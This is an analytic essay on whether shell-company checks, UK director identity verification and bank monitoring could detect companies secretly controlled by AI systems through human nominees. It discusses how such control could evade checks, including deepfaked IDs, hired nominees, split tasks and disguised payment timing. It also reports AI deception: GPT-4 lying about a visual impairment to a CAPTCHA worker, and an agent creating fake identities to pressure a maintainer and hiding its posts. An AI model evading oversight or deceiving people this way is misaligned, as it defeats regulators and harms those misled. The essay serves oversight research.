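In the second round, the researchers also approached banks, which matter more because a company that can't hold or move money is of limited use. For *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) set up a dozen companies in places ranging from New Zealand to Bangladesh, then sent 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks to ask for a corporate account. This time the emails were truthful, because the companies were real, one of the researchers owned them, and the emails described his actual consulting work. The banks answered 22.7 per cent of the emails.

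Banks were more likely to refuse or ignore a company from Pakistan, or one whose owner insisted on secrecy, but they did not check such customers more carefully. Whether the company claimed a turnover of $500,000 or $30 million made no significant difference. These results mostly contradicted the predictions the researchers had collected from 116 scholars of international political economy, who expected banks to react strongly to risk.

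That account comes from a 2021 draft. The final paper, *Banking Bad?* (2025), seems slightly less critical of the banks. Its abstract, published with the replication data, describes them as "moderately responsive to risk" but not to reward, and the effects as small.

The draft attributes the pattern to banks following scripts. A large bank writes its procedure for new customers into checklists so that employees don't improvise, and checklists are hard to adapt to an unusual customer. The result on turnover supports this, because a bank that knowingly took risks for money would presumably have been keener on the company with $30 million.

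About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that these had to be the owner's, so a representative's passport might have been enough. Ana, who takes orders from an AI system, would not need this loophole, because she is the owner.

### Replies are not accounts

All these figures describe replies to emails. In the first round the researchers ended each exchange once they had an answer, so a provider that asked for nothing at first could still have asked for a passport before filing the papers. Allred and colleagues think this is unlikely. In an earlier study Sharman had followed 45 firms to the final step, and none changed its answer. He completed three of the purchases, in Nevada, Britain and the Seychelles. Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* (2016) reports that an NPR journalist repeated the exercise in 2012. A firm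 in Belize followed the identity rule, but one in Delaware supplied a company without asking questions.

The bank replies are weaker evidence, because a bank that emails a list of required documents hasn't opened an account. A compliance officer or a compulsory branch visit may still stop the customer. The emails also didn't test transaction monitoring, which begins only once an account is in use. But Findley and colleagues cite some evidence from inside banks, a 2011 survey by the British regulator which found that over half of banks failed to carry out the extra checks that high-risk customers require.

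It is also unclear how to count the firms that didn't reply. If they stayed silent because the customer looked suspicious, their silence was a kind of check. The researchers tested this by sending these firms a harmless email asking whether they were still in business and took international customers. Fewer than 5 per cent replied, so most of them probably don't answer emails from strangers. A determined customer loses little time on such firms, so the figure of 22 per cent of replies is more useful than the figure of 8.4 per cent of emails.

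The sample may also make the industry look more careful than it is. The researchers found most of the firms through internet searches, and providers that avoid publicity are probably less careful than those that advertise.

### Trying again

A customer whom one provider turns away can go to another. Suppose each approach succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n approaches fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability

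1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each approach has a 5 per cent chance of success, 50 approaches give about a 92 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A check that stops 95 approaches in 100 would therefore stop only about one in 13 people willing to make 50. At 8.4 per cent, the rate in the first round of Global Shell Games, 12 approaches give a 65 per cent chance and 50 give almost 99 per cent.

Allred and colleagues write that a criminal would succeed, on average, within four attempts, but that is true only if a request for an uncertified document counts as no obstacle. In their sample, 8.9 per cent of emails led to an offer with no photo identification required, which implies about 11 attempts. Four may still be the relevant figure for somebody with a good forgery, and 11 for somebody with no document to show.

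The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but they might not be. If 50 banks used the same screening service and all followed its decision, the 50 attempts would amount to one, and the chance of success would still be 5 per cent.

Someone may also notice the pattern. Suppose that each failed attempt carries a 2 per cent chance that somebody links it to the others and shuts the applicant out everywhere. With p at 5 per cent, the applicant gets through before that happens about 72 per cent of the time. If the chance of linking is 20 per cent, this falls to 21 per cent. A fairly weak check can therefore become quite a strong one if firms can connect the applications. Both linking chances are invented, and there is little evidence about the true figure. The researchers wrote 33 versions of their email in case providers forwarded identical ones to each other, so their success rates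 apply to applications that nobody had much chance to link.

Only someone who sees many applications can link them. A service provider knows only its own customers, but the staff of a central register can search for one director behind 40 companies. The United States will lose the ability to run such searches on domestic companies when it deletes their ownership reports.

An AI system could write a thousand applications with little more effort than one, so it would be limited more by the supply of identity documents than by the work of applying. Most firms that set up companies or open accounts ask to see somebody's passport, and if the same person applied to 50 banks in a month, shared records would reveal it.

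### How concealed owners come to light

Initial checks often play little part in exposing hidden owners. Many cases begin with an investigation into another crime. Money laundering requires a predicate offence, the underlying crime that produced the money, and an investigator looking into a bribe has a reason to follow the payment through any number of companies until it reaches a person.

Allred and colleagues recount the case of Vadim Mikerin, a Russian nuclear executive based near Washington. American agents suspected kickbacks in the sale of Russian uranium, and before confronting him in 2014 they filled a room with diagrams of his alleged dealings through shell companies. They pressed him to become an informant. He was soon arrested and later agreed to plead guilty. The agents did not need an ownership register to identify him because their investigation began with the uranium sales.

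Insiders can expose information that has been kept out of documents. A former employee of the British arms company BAE Systems gave the first details of its secret payments, and newspaper reporters followed them up. American court documents later described how offshore shell companies had hidden who BAE's "marketing advisors" were and how much it paid them.

Leaks, by contrast, expose a firm's clients whether or not anyone suspects them. The Panama Papers of 2016 covered more than 200,000 offshore companies from the files of a single law firm, Mossack Fonseca. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, by ICIJ, the journalists' consortium behind that investigation, lists three more leaks: the Paradise Papers, the FinCEN Files and the Pandora Papers. But a leak can reveal a hidden owner only if somebody wrote down the name or kept the correspondence,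 so the leaked file on Ana's company might name only Ana.

Private disputes can also expose hidden owners. An owner who falls out with a business partner or a nominee may have to choose between losing the asset and explaining to a court why it is his. Spouses also know a lot. A Senate investigation found that in 2005 a prospective client told an American seller of offshore companies that he wanted to protect his assets from his ex-wife and "Uncle Sam". Spending can reveal owners too, because neighbours may notice a large house that a modest official salary doesn't explain.

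Sometimes investigators reach only the person whose name is on the paperwork. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, opens with the GT Group, which formed shell companies, including some that laundered money for Mexico's Sinaloa cartel. A New Zealand court convicted Lu Zhang on 74 counts of giving a false address, then quickly released her when it became clear that she knew of no other crimes. Everything else the group did was legal in New Zealand.

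Collections of cases are good evidence of how people hide their ownership of companies, but they include only people who were found. They therefore can't show how many stay hidden, or how often each of these routes leads to a hidden owner. The best known collection is *The Puppet Masters* (2011), from the World Bank and its partners in the Stolen Asset Recovery Initiative. According to Sharman, 150 of its 213 cases of grand corruption involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts, which laundered $56.4 billion. The FATF published another collection, *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership*, in 2018 with the Egmont Group, a network of national agencies that receive suspicious activity reports.

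A collection of known cases can make criminal investigations seem better at finding hidden owners than they are. Suppose 1,000 companies have hidden owners, and 100 of them commit a crime that the police investigate. The police identify 50 of the owners, and nobody ever identifies the other 950. The collection would contain only those 50 companies, and every owner in it would have been found through an investigation of another crime. Yet 95 per cent of the owners would still be hidden, including all 900 whose companies gave the police no reason to look.

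Leaks suffer less from this problem because the files include clients whom nobody was investigating, but they cover only the firms whose files leaked. Experiments avoid it altogether because the researchers know how many hidden owners they invented. Global Shell Games therefore deserves more weight than a much larger number of court cases, even though nobody in it bought more than a handful of companies.

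### From a hidden human to a hidden AI

The argument from this evidence to AI has four premises:

1. Hidden human controllers often pass the checks.
2. They pass because firms look at documents and rarely establish who makes the decisions, which would be just as true if an AI system made them.
3. An AI system could supply what the firms ask for.
4. Once past the checks, an AI system would be no easier to find than a human.

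If all four are true, registers and customer checks would often miss an AI-controlled company.

There is good evidence that hidden human controllers often pass the checks made by corporate service providers, but only suggestive evidence that they often pass those made by banks. The evidence doesn't support a claim stronger than "often", because many providers did ask for proof of identity or refuse the customer.

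The case for the second premise is stronger than the experiments alone suggest. Global Shell Games counts a demand for a certified passport as a successful check, because it would expose a human who wanted to stay anonymous. It wouldn't expose the AI system behind Ana, because she would send her own passport. So the measured failure rates probably understate how often an AI system with a willing human would get through. They are a better guide to how often an AI system without human help would get through, since it would need a firm that asks for no identification.

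An AI system could supply some of what firms want, but not all of it. The entire first round took place in short business emails in English, which current AI systems can write easily. However, an AI system can't visit a branch in person and has no legal identity to prove. A human controller who can't find a nominee can use his own name, whereas an AI system must borrow somebody's identity, as North Korean remote workers do when they take jobs under other people's names, or find a person who will lend one openly. The third premise is therefore true only with a person's help, and that person could reveal the arrangement.

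The fourth premise is the least secure, because many of the ways hidden owners are found depend on their being human. Criminals usually want to spend the money, so it has to reach them eventually, and investigators can follow it. An AI system that kept all the profits in the company would leave no personal purchases, such as a house or yacht, to trace. It has no former spouse who might expose it and no friends to whom it might boast. Since the law gives it no claim to the company's assets, it could not start the sort of lawsuit that requires a hidden owner to reveal their identity. Prosecutors also couldn't offer it a shorter sentence in return for information.

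Some of these differences also help investigators. Fear of prison makes human accomplices cautious and gives them a reason to cooperate once they are in trouble. The people an AI system hired would have that fear even though the system would not, and they might feel little loyalty to software. The system would also need computing power, which somebody must host and pay for, whereas a human controller can keep his plans in his head.

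It isn't clear whether an AI controller would be harder to find overall than a hidden human one. If an AI-controlled company committed fraud, the police would have a victim and a payment to trace, much as they would with a human-controlled company, and they would probably find Ana. To find the AI system, they would have to keep investigating after they had found a real owner whose papers were in order. If the company committed no crime, the police would have no predicate offence to investigate, and discovery would depend mostly on what Ana and her colleagues knew and whether they chose to tell anyone.

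## Verified identities and hired human nominees

Identity verification can show that a company's director exists and is who she claims to be, but not that she makes the company's decisions. It compares her face with a document, and perhaps the document with official records, but none of these shows who tells her what to sign.

According to Arbel and colleagues, a bank considering a loan to an American LLC looks it up in the state registry, finds the managing members and contacts them to confirm that the applicant has authority to act. But a managing member who takes every instruction from somebody else has the same authority as any other, and could truthfully confirm it to the bank.

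### Britain's first year of verification

Britain is the best place to see what identity checks achieve, because it has just verified the identities of most of its company directors. Its company registry, Companies House (2025), concedes that registration used to rely "heavily on trust", with few formal checks on who was behind a business. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity before they take office. New "persons with significant control", the register's term for beneficial owners, have 14 days to verify theirs. Existing directors had to verify by their company's next confirmation statement, the annual filing that keeps its register entry current. They could verify free online or pay an authorised firm, such as an accountant.

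About 90 per cent of live companies had complied with the identity checks after a year, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). The process led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) gives the number of verified appointments as 12.18 million, or 86 per cent of those due by then. One person can hold several appointments, so this is not a count of people. Companies House had expected six to seven million people to verify.

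Companies House prevented over 4,200 suspicious filings, including more than 2,700 attempts to form a company. It credits "enhanced detection" in general, so it isn't clear how many identity verification alone would have stopped. On the other hand, the figures leave out people who never applied because they had no real director to present, and nobody can count them.

The check still has gaps. Mondaq's *Guide to identity verification* says it doesn't yet cover companies that serve as directors of other companies. Irwin Mitchell's *Identity verification* reports that Companies House has also delayed verifying the people who file documents to November 2026 at the earliest.

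In *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*, Shareflo, which sells software for company records, tries to estimate how many invented directors remain. It began with 52,397 private companies that were materially overdue with their confirmation statement on 1 September 2026 and had not been similarly late a year before. By 19 September, 13,401 of them had put this right. In another 5,321, every director had verified their identity for another company. That left 33,675 companies, about 1 per cent of those Shareflo examined, with at least one director who showed no sign of having verified.

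Shareflo has a reasonable case that the new rule is blocking these filings. A company can't file its statement until every director has verified, and the number of companies between one and twelve months late rose by 138.5 per cent in a year, while shorter and much longer delays changed far less. But real people can also fail to verify. In its guide *Companies House identity verification*, the accountancy firm Wellers attributes most failures to misunderstandings about who must verify and how. Law Debenture's *Millions of directors still unverified* reports that Companies House has acknowledged problems with its online route. Southworth (2026) writes in *Six months into Companies House identity verification process* that only about a third of the people expected to verify had reportedly done so by May, so many were still unverified that summer.

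Shareflo's method may also flag honest directors. It looks for signs that a director has verified their identity elsewhere, and someone with only one directorship may have had nowhere else to do so. Shareflo accepts that it hasn't shown any particular company to be fraudulent.

The first prosecutions involved real people. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) describes two directors who verified after their deadlines. Jill White, from Buckinghamshire, was about nine months late and verified shortly before she appeared in court. The other was Modinat Banjo, from London. Their cases show that a director who verifies late may still be a real person, but not how often late directors are invented, because an invented director can't be prosecuted. The figure of 33,675 is therefore an upper limit on the number of companies in this group with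 invented directors, and the true number could be much lower.

Identity verification should be good at catching invented people, and it makes a stolen identity harder to use. But it can't catch a real person who verifies honestly and then signs whatever somebody else sends. Biometric Update's *Mandatory identity verification for UK companies goes live* reports a claim by Graham Barrow, a fraud expert, that people were already being paid £500 to become "ghost directors". He also said he had seen a significant increase in British proxies for companies controlled from overseas. That is one expert's impression, but if invented directors no longer pass the check, the price of hiring real ones should rise. Official statistics would count each of those proxies as a successful verification.

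### Can an AI system invent a person?

An AI system with no human helper would have to pass identity checks with an invented or stolen identity. The best public test of this comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, April 2025) is a set of tasks that measure whether AI systems could copy themselves and keep running without human help. One task required a model to create a picture of a made-up identity card and a matching selfie, and use them to fool a simple KYC system.

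Every model failed the know-your-customer (KYC) test in AISI's paper *RepliBench*. According to the accompanying post, the models often tried to draw an identity card from scratch with graphics code, and the results were too simple to be convincing. AISI concluded that models would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system "without human enablers". But it expected KYC scores to improve substantially, because developers had released better image generators since the test.

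In December 2025, AISI reported newer results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded over 60 per cent of the time. AISI lists passing KYC checks among the skills that RepliBench measures, but these scores combine several evaluations and don't give a pass rate for the KYC task. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that models did best at obtaining money and computing power, the category that includes the KYC task, and worse at copying themselves and staying in place.

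AISI warned that its tasks were simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. No later score for the KYC task seems to be public. Models have improved a lot since the summer of 2025, so it would be a mistake to rely on their failures in April of that year.

Remote identity checks depend on photographs and short videos being hard to fake. Deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated images or videos, make faking them easier. In *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025), Knobel argues that where people can form a company and open its account entirely online, an AI agent could give a false name and supply a fabricated passport image.

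How well a faked image works depends on what the check compares it with. A check that only looks at the image will pass a good enough fake, but one that looks up the passport in official records will reject an invented person because there is no record to find. Reading the passport's chip also helps, since the issuing state signs the data on it and an image generator can't produce that signature. A stolen identity is more dangerous because the record is genuine and only the face has to be faked. Deepfakes are therefore a serious problem for weak remote checks and a smaller one for strong checks. Global Shell Games found some firms that asked for no documents at all, and deepfakes would have made little difference there.

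An AI system with a willing nominee would need none of this.

### AI systems that hire people

The best known case of an AI system recruiting a person is from 2023. During safety tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, the model, with some help from the testers, got a worker on an odd-jobs website to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. This was a single small task, but the worker did ask whether he was dealing with a robot, and he accepted the model's false claim that it had a visual impairment.

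Since then, people have built marketplaces for the purpose. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs to people and pay them through escrow. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 listings publicly visible on one day that month. Ninety-nine of them had come through channels meant for software. The median pay was $25 per worker, and a typical listing drew 29 applications.

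AI systems didn't necessarily write the 99 advertisements on their own initiative. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that humans can also use the software channels, and that AI agents can post through the ordinary website. They found suggestive cases, such as a coding assistant's account that advertised parts of a larger task, but couldn't rule out a person behind them. Even among the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no worker hired. One of the researchers applied for a small task and did it, but the advertiser never accepted the application or paid.

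The study found six kinds of abuse, including fraudulent accounts and impersonation, but none of the six was fronting a company. The four listings seeking an identity stand-in paid the most, at a median of $60 an hour. Mehta and Deshkumar's example of such a listing came through the website rather than the software channels. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that researchers would need to repeat the measurement on other platforms and over a longer period before generalising from it.

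The most important finding for nominees is that workers on RentAHuman had no reliable way to tell who or what was hiring them. The site has a field for the type of advertiser, but it was set to "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from the software channels.

AI systems have also tried to pressure people. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic during a test of AI agents' hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier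 posts to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity.

The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had given it open internet access, switched off some of its developer's safeguards and, in some runs, set up the task so badly that it seemed to have no legitimate solution. AISI isn't sure to what extent the agent believed the people were real.

This is good evidence that an AI system can decide by itself to use fake people to influence real ones, but weak evidence about nominees. Opening an account on a software site is much easier than opening one at a bank, and the agent needed only a single approval, whereas a nominee has to cooperate for years. The attempt also failed. AISI has separately found that larger models are better at changing people's political views in conversation, but agreeing with a chatbot about a policy has no consequences for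 the person, while becoming a director might.

### Americans who fronted for North Korean workers

How people behave as fronts is better documented. For years, North Korea has placed software developers in remote jobs at American companies, in violation of sanctions. The developers need American identities to get hired, and they often need someone in the United States to receive the company's laptop and connect it to the internet so they can keep the job. Prosecutors call a house full of these laptops a laptop farm.

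The closest parallel to a corporate nominee is a person who lends his name to someone else's job application. The Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* describes three men who did this, Alexander Travis, Jason Salazar and Audricus Phagnasay. They let overseas workers apply for jobs in their names and open bank accounts to receive the pay. The arrangement got past the employers' video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. Fingerprints are among the strongest proofs of identity, but they didn't expose the arrangement, presumably because the man named on the application gave them himself.

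Minh Vong of Maryland got jobs under his own name and let a man in Shenyang, China, do the work, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*. The Record's *Maryland man sentenced for N. Korea IT worker scheme* reports that he had 13 employers between 2021 and 2024, and some of the work was for the Federal Aviation Administration.

Other helpers used stolen identities. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang also formed shell companies with bank accounts to make the workers look like employees of real American businesses. These companies had no staff or operations, yet their accounts received millions of dollars, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Christina Chapman of Arizona ran a laptop farm that served workers at more than 300 companies,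 according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025).

| Helpers | Whose identity | Proceeds | Helpers' pay | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay | Their own | About $1.28 million | At least $59,347 between them | 12 months for Travis |
| Vong | His own | Over $970,000 | Share unclear | 15 months |
| Kejia and Zhenxing Wang | At least 80 stolen | Over $5 million | Nearly $700,000 among six helpers | 108 and 92 months |
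| Chapman | Other people's | Over $17 million | $176,850 | 102 months |

Hiring people as fronts seems to be cheap, even for work that can lead to prison. Where both the helpers' pay and the proceeds are known, the helpers received between about 1 and 14 per cent of the proceeds. Salazar earned about $4,500 and Phagnasay about $3,450.

These schemes also lasted. The Wangs' ran from about 2021 until October 2024, when federal agents searched eight places in three states and seized more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices, along with the shell companies' websites. The authorities later seized 29 financial accounts. The Justice Department doesn't say what lead started the investigation, but the searches worked because the helpers had evidence in their homes. They could then plead guilty and describe what they had done. The investigation reached the people who lived in the United States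 and had put their names to companies and accounts. Most of the people they worked with escaped, including eight defendants indicted in June 2025 who remain at large.

The cases of Travis and Vong are similar to that of an AI system using a human nominee, in that a real person passed the identity check and somebody else did the job. The comparison is weaker on the risk of being caught and prosecuted. An employer posts a laptop to its new recruit, but nobody needs to post anything similar to the director of a small trading company. Vong and the others also lied to employers about who would do the work, which gave prosecutors a fraud to charge, whereas Ana, the director who takes orders from an AI system, might never have to lie to anyone. The court cases include only people who were caught.

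### What a nominee can do to the AI system

A hired nominee can pass identity checks, but he is the weakest part of the arrangement. He can empty the bank account, resign, tell someone about the arrangement, or reveal it when a banker or police officer questions him. The AI system has no legal remedy, because the company legally belongs to the nominee.

Identity verification strengthens a hired nominee's position against the company's hidden controller. A real director whose passport is on file can go to the bank, prove who he is and take back the account, a risk the controller avoids by inventing a director and holding all the passwords. So a check that tests only identity still helps somewhat against hidden controllers, because it forces them to depend on someone who can betray them.

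The danger to the controller grows with time and with the number of nominees. If each nominee has a chance q of defecting in any year, independently of the others, the chance that all n of them stay loyal for t years is

(1 − q)^(nt).

Suppose that q, each nominee's independent chance of defecting in a given year, is 10 per cent. A single nominee then has a 59 per cent chance of staying quiet for five years. With 20 nominees, the chance that nobody defects in the first year is only 12 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is invented, but the risk of a defection would still grow with the number of nominees if q were somewhat higher or lower. Even if an AI system could run hundreds of companies with little extra effort, it would find it hard to keep hundreds of nominees quiet.

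The temptation to steal also grows as the company succeeds. In the earlier example, Ana earned €36,000 a year and her company kept €204,000, so after one year the account would hold more than five times her annual fee.

However, a nominee can defect without exposing the AI's role. One who steals the money would end the AI's control of the company and would have good reason to keep quiet. One who resigns leaves only a change of director on the register, which is a common event. A nominee who talks could alert the authorities, but somebody would still have to believe him and have a reason to act. A bank might well close the account, but the police might reasonably see no crime to investigate.

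The North Korean cases suggest that fronts can stay loyal for a long time. Travis and the others received other people's wages in bank accounts under their own names, and the vast majority of the money still went overseas. Perhaps they preferred a steady income to a single theft, or were afraid of the people they worked for. They had also broken the law themselves, which gave them a good reason not to call the police. An AI system could benefit from a nominee's preference for steady income. It might also try threats, as the agent in AISI's test tried pressure, but a nominee who had broken no law would have less to fear from exposure.

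A more serious reply is that the nominee may not know whom he serves. The Justice Department writes that North Korean workers use both "witting and unwitting" third parties. Lu Zhang, the New Zealand director in the GT Group case, knew of no crime beyond the false addresses she had given. The workers on RentAHuman couldn't tell whether a person or a program had hired them. A nominee who believes he works for a private investor abroad can't reveal that the investor is an AI system, even if he answers every question honestly.

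A nominee may not know what his employer is, but he knows that he has one. He could tell a banker that he doesn't choose the suppliers, has never refused an instruction and has never met the person who instructs him. That would be enough to show that he isn't in charge, which a passport can't show. It wouldn't distinguish an AI system from a reclusive human, but most of the task is finding out that the named director doesn't make the decisions.

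An AI system could also divide the work so that no one knew much, with one person signing the accounts, another dealing with the landlord and another visiting the bank. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* raises a related problem for marketplaces, where a filter would have to recognise a harmful combination of steps that each look harmless. But the role of director is hard to divide, because someone has to be named on the register, and banks and tax authorities send that person letters.

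### Knobel's proposal for a human in person

Knobel would require at least one human behind every company and make that person liable. His article calls this a simple solution to a science-fiction problem, and it has several parts:

- The human would live in the country where the company is formed.
- The human would appear in person, for example at a police station or a bank.
- The same check would apply whenever the company's ownership changed, so that an AI system couldn't buy an existing company instead of forming one.
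- Countries could also require a licensed professional to confirm that the human was present.
- Remote company formation would stop until there was a reliable way to tell real videos from fake ones.

Requiring people to appear in person would stop almost all use of deepfakes, since an AI system can't present a generated face at a police station. The rule on changes of ownership is also sensible, because a check that applied only at formation would create a market in companies that had already passed it. But as Knobel acknowledges, an AI agent could hire a nominee remotely to go in its place. The case of Travis and his fellow defendants shows how well that can work, since fingerprinting didn't reveal that somebody else was doing the job. A visit to a police station wouldn't reveal that somebody other than the nominee was running the company either.

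In-person checks would burden everyone else. EU law requires member states to allow online formation of at least private limited companies, so most of Europe probably couldn't ban online formation without changing that law first. The residence rule could even make detection harder, because a company that hires a stranger as its director on behalf of an AI system looks normal when thousands of honest companies also hire strangers. Singapore already requires a locally resident director, and firms there supply nominees to foreign founders who have nobody suitable.

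Liability is the more useful half of the proposal, because it affects what the nominee does after the check. A nominee who is liable for the company's conduct has a reason to find out who is giving the orders and to refuse bad ones. If the nominee does this seriously, the AI no longer controls the company, even if no check ever detected it.

Whether he does so depends on what he expects to happen. Suppose a ghost director gets £500 and would face a £20,000 bill if the authorities pursued him. If he cares only about money, he should refuse when he thinks the chance of being pursued is above 2.5 per cent. The British court fined the two directors who had verified late £166 and £80 before costs, which wouldn't deter many people even if they were certain to be caught. American penalties are much heavier. The court ordered Phagnasay to forfeit $681,926, nearly 200 times what he had earned, so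 on the same reasoning a chance of about half a per cent should have been enough to deter him, but it wasn't. The prosecutor said the arrangement had seemed to the three men "like easy money", which suggests that they hadn't thought much about the penalty.

It seems harsh to make a nominee pay for a company's conduct if he was deceived into believing that a respectable investor owned the company, and he is unlikely to have enough money to compensate its victims anyway. But making ignorance a full defence would encourage AI systems to keep their nominees ignorant and discourage nominees from asking questions. A fairer rule would hold a director liable for signing documents he hadn't tried to understand, whether or not he knew who had sent them.

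Licensed professionals have more to lose, and Britain already makes authorised firms legally accountable for the identity checks they perform. ACCA's *Companies House identity verification* notes that these checks are different from customer due diligence, so an accountant who confirms that a director is who she claims to be hasn't confirmed that she runs the company. Knobel's version would require the professional to confirm that a human is present, which is hardly more demanding. If a director has to appear in person anyway, somebody could use the meeting to explain what she would be liable for and ask how the company makes its decisions. A well-prepared nominee could lie, but the explanation might deter one who had answered an advertisement for an easy £500.

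## Unusual account behaviour as a signal

Identity checks happen only once or a few times, but a bank can monitor a company's account for as long as it stays open. If an AI system made the company's decisions, that might show in the pattern of payments or in how the company used online banking. Banks already monitor both, although they are looking for money launderers and thieves.

### From a payment to a report

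Monitoring starts from the activity that the bank expected when it opened the account. Ana's company, for example, might be expected to receive €50,000 a month from customers and make regular payments to a few suppliers and a landlord. Software looks for departures from this profile in the size, frequency and pattern of transactions and in the parties involved, according to *Anti-Money Laundering Systems Using Deep Learning* (2025).

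Banks still rely mainly on fixed rules to detect unusual account behaviour, according to *BlazingAML* (2026). A rule might flag any large payment to a new country, or a run of cash deposits just below the amount that the bank must report. Statistical models instead learn from past cases and give each account or payment a score, and the bank investigates those with the highest scores. Some models examine whole networks of payments, because a launderer who spreads money over 20 accounts may look ordinary in each of them.

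An analyst then decides whether each alert has an innocent explanation, needs deeper investigation or should be reported as suspicious, as *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes. A suspicious activity report goes to a national agency, which compares it with other reports and passes useful ones to the police.

Suppose Ana's company pays €90,000 to a new supplier in Vietnam. The software flags the payment, the analyst asks for the invoice and the shipping papers, and both are genuine. The analyst properly closes the alert and has no reason to ask who chose the supplier.

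The usual claim is that 95 per cent of automatic alerts are false. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) repeats it and adds that most suspicious activity goes undetected, but attributes this only to "some statistics". It also describes banks reviewing thousands of alerts every week. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* gives no percentage but agrees that alerts rarely lead to reports. Better numbers are hard to get because banks keep their transaction data confidential, so the 95 per cent is best treated as a rough industry estimate. A "false" alert may also just be one that an analyst closed, which doesn't prove that the customer was innocent.

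Researchers can avoid the secrecy by using synthetic data. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) tests ways of finding people who split a large sum into many small transfers. More than half of the alerts from two existing methods were false, while about 70 per cent of the alerts from the best new method were correct for most patterns. But researchers decide how common and how typical the launderers in synthetic data are, so these results probably overstate how well the software would work on real data.

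The share of alerts that are false is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of innocent customers the software flags. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers, of whom 50 are money launderers, and its software flags 1,000 customers, including all 50 launderers. Then 95 per cent of the alerts are false, even though the software flags fewer than 1 per cent of the innocent customers.

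### What a login session adds

A bank can also study how somebody uses an online account by recording the device and browser, rough location, time of day, typing rhythm, mouse movements and route through the pages. Banks usually do this to catch a thief who has the right password but types differently from the customer. The same data might show whether a person or an AI agent is operating the account.

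There is some good evidence that unusual account behaviour can signal the use of an AI system. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. They ran seven AI browsing agents through these tasks about 1,000 times each and asked 56 students to complete the same tasks. The students typed more slowly and much less evenly than the agents. They also moved the mouse in a continuous path, whereas the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked.

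A classifier that used this behaviour could tell the seven agents and the students apart with an F1 score of 0.999. This score counts both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A classifier that used only browser and device details scored 0.82, because several agents ran in identical browsers. When Wang and colleagues tested the behavioural classifier on a task it hadn't seen before, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Some of that drop may come from confusing one agent with another, which wouldn't matter to a bank that only wanted to know whether a human was there. Adding the browser details raised the score above 0.93.

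Existing tools do worse. Wang and colleagues found that the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, fully blocked one of seven agents. That agent, Manus, is listed in Cloudflare's directory of bots that identify themselves.

Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, found a similar weakness in detectors that classify sessions only as human or bot. They trained four such detectors and tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude operated a browser. Three of the detectors classified between 30 and 39 per cent of the sessions as human. The fourth caught them all, but relied on features that the researchers consider coincidental. When they added "AI agent" as a third category, the detectors caught every agent. The human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs rather than doing ordinary tasks, but the result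 held when the researchers removed the features that most obviously depended on the task.

Choudhary and colleagues had expected agents to pause while the model decided what to do and then make several quick moves. But the detectors still caught every agent after the researchers removed all the features designed to capture this pattern. The detectors were recognising the software that operated the browser, which sends clicks to a page differently from a physical mouse, and the researchers call this "not evidence of agent reasoning".

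That limits what a bank could learn. A shop owner who tells an agent to pay the rent would produce the same kind of session as an AI system that had decided to rent the shop. And because Ana makes payments herself on the AI's instructions, all her sessions would look human.

### Night work, speed, regularity and software access

Round-the-clock account activity is weak evidence that an AI system controls a company. An AI system doesn't sleep, but any company can schedule payments for any hour, and one that sells abroad receives them at all hours. Companies also buy AI agents partly because they work around the clock. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists 24-hour responsiveness among the benefits of agents that manage a company's cash. An AI system that works through Ana could also avoid showing this pattern by sending her instructions at night for payments to be made in the morning.

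The speed of a company's decisions might be more revealing. If a company accepts a complicated offer within 20 seconds of receiving it, probably no person has read it. But the bank sees only the payment, and a payment made 20 seconds after a supplier's bill arrives could come from ordinary software that matches bills to orders and pays those that agree.

Regular payments are a poor sign that an AI system controls a company. Payroll, rent and loan repayments are supposed to be regular, and a business owner can make them more so with standing orders. There is also no strong reason to expect an AI system that runs a whole business to pay at fixed intervals, because it would respond to irregular changes in customer demand and prices, much as a human manager does.

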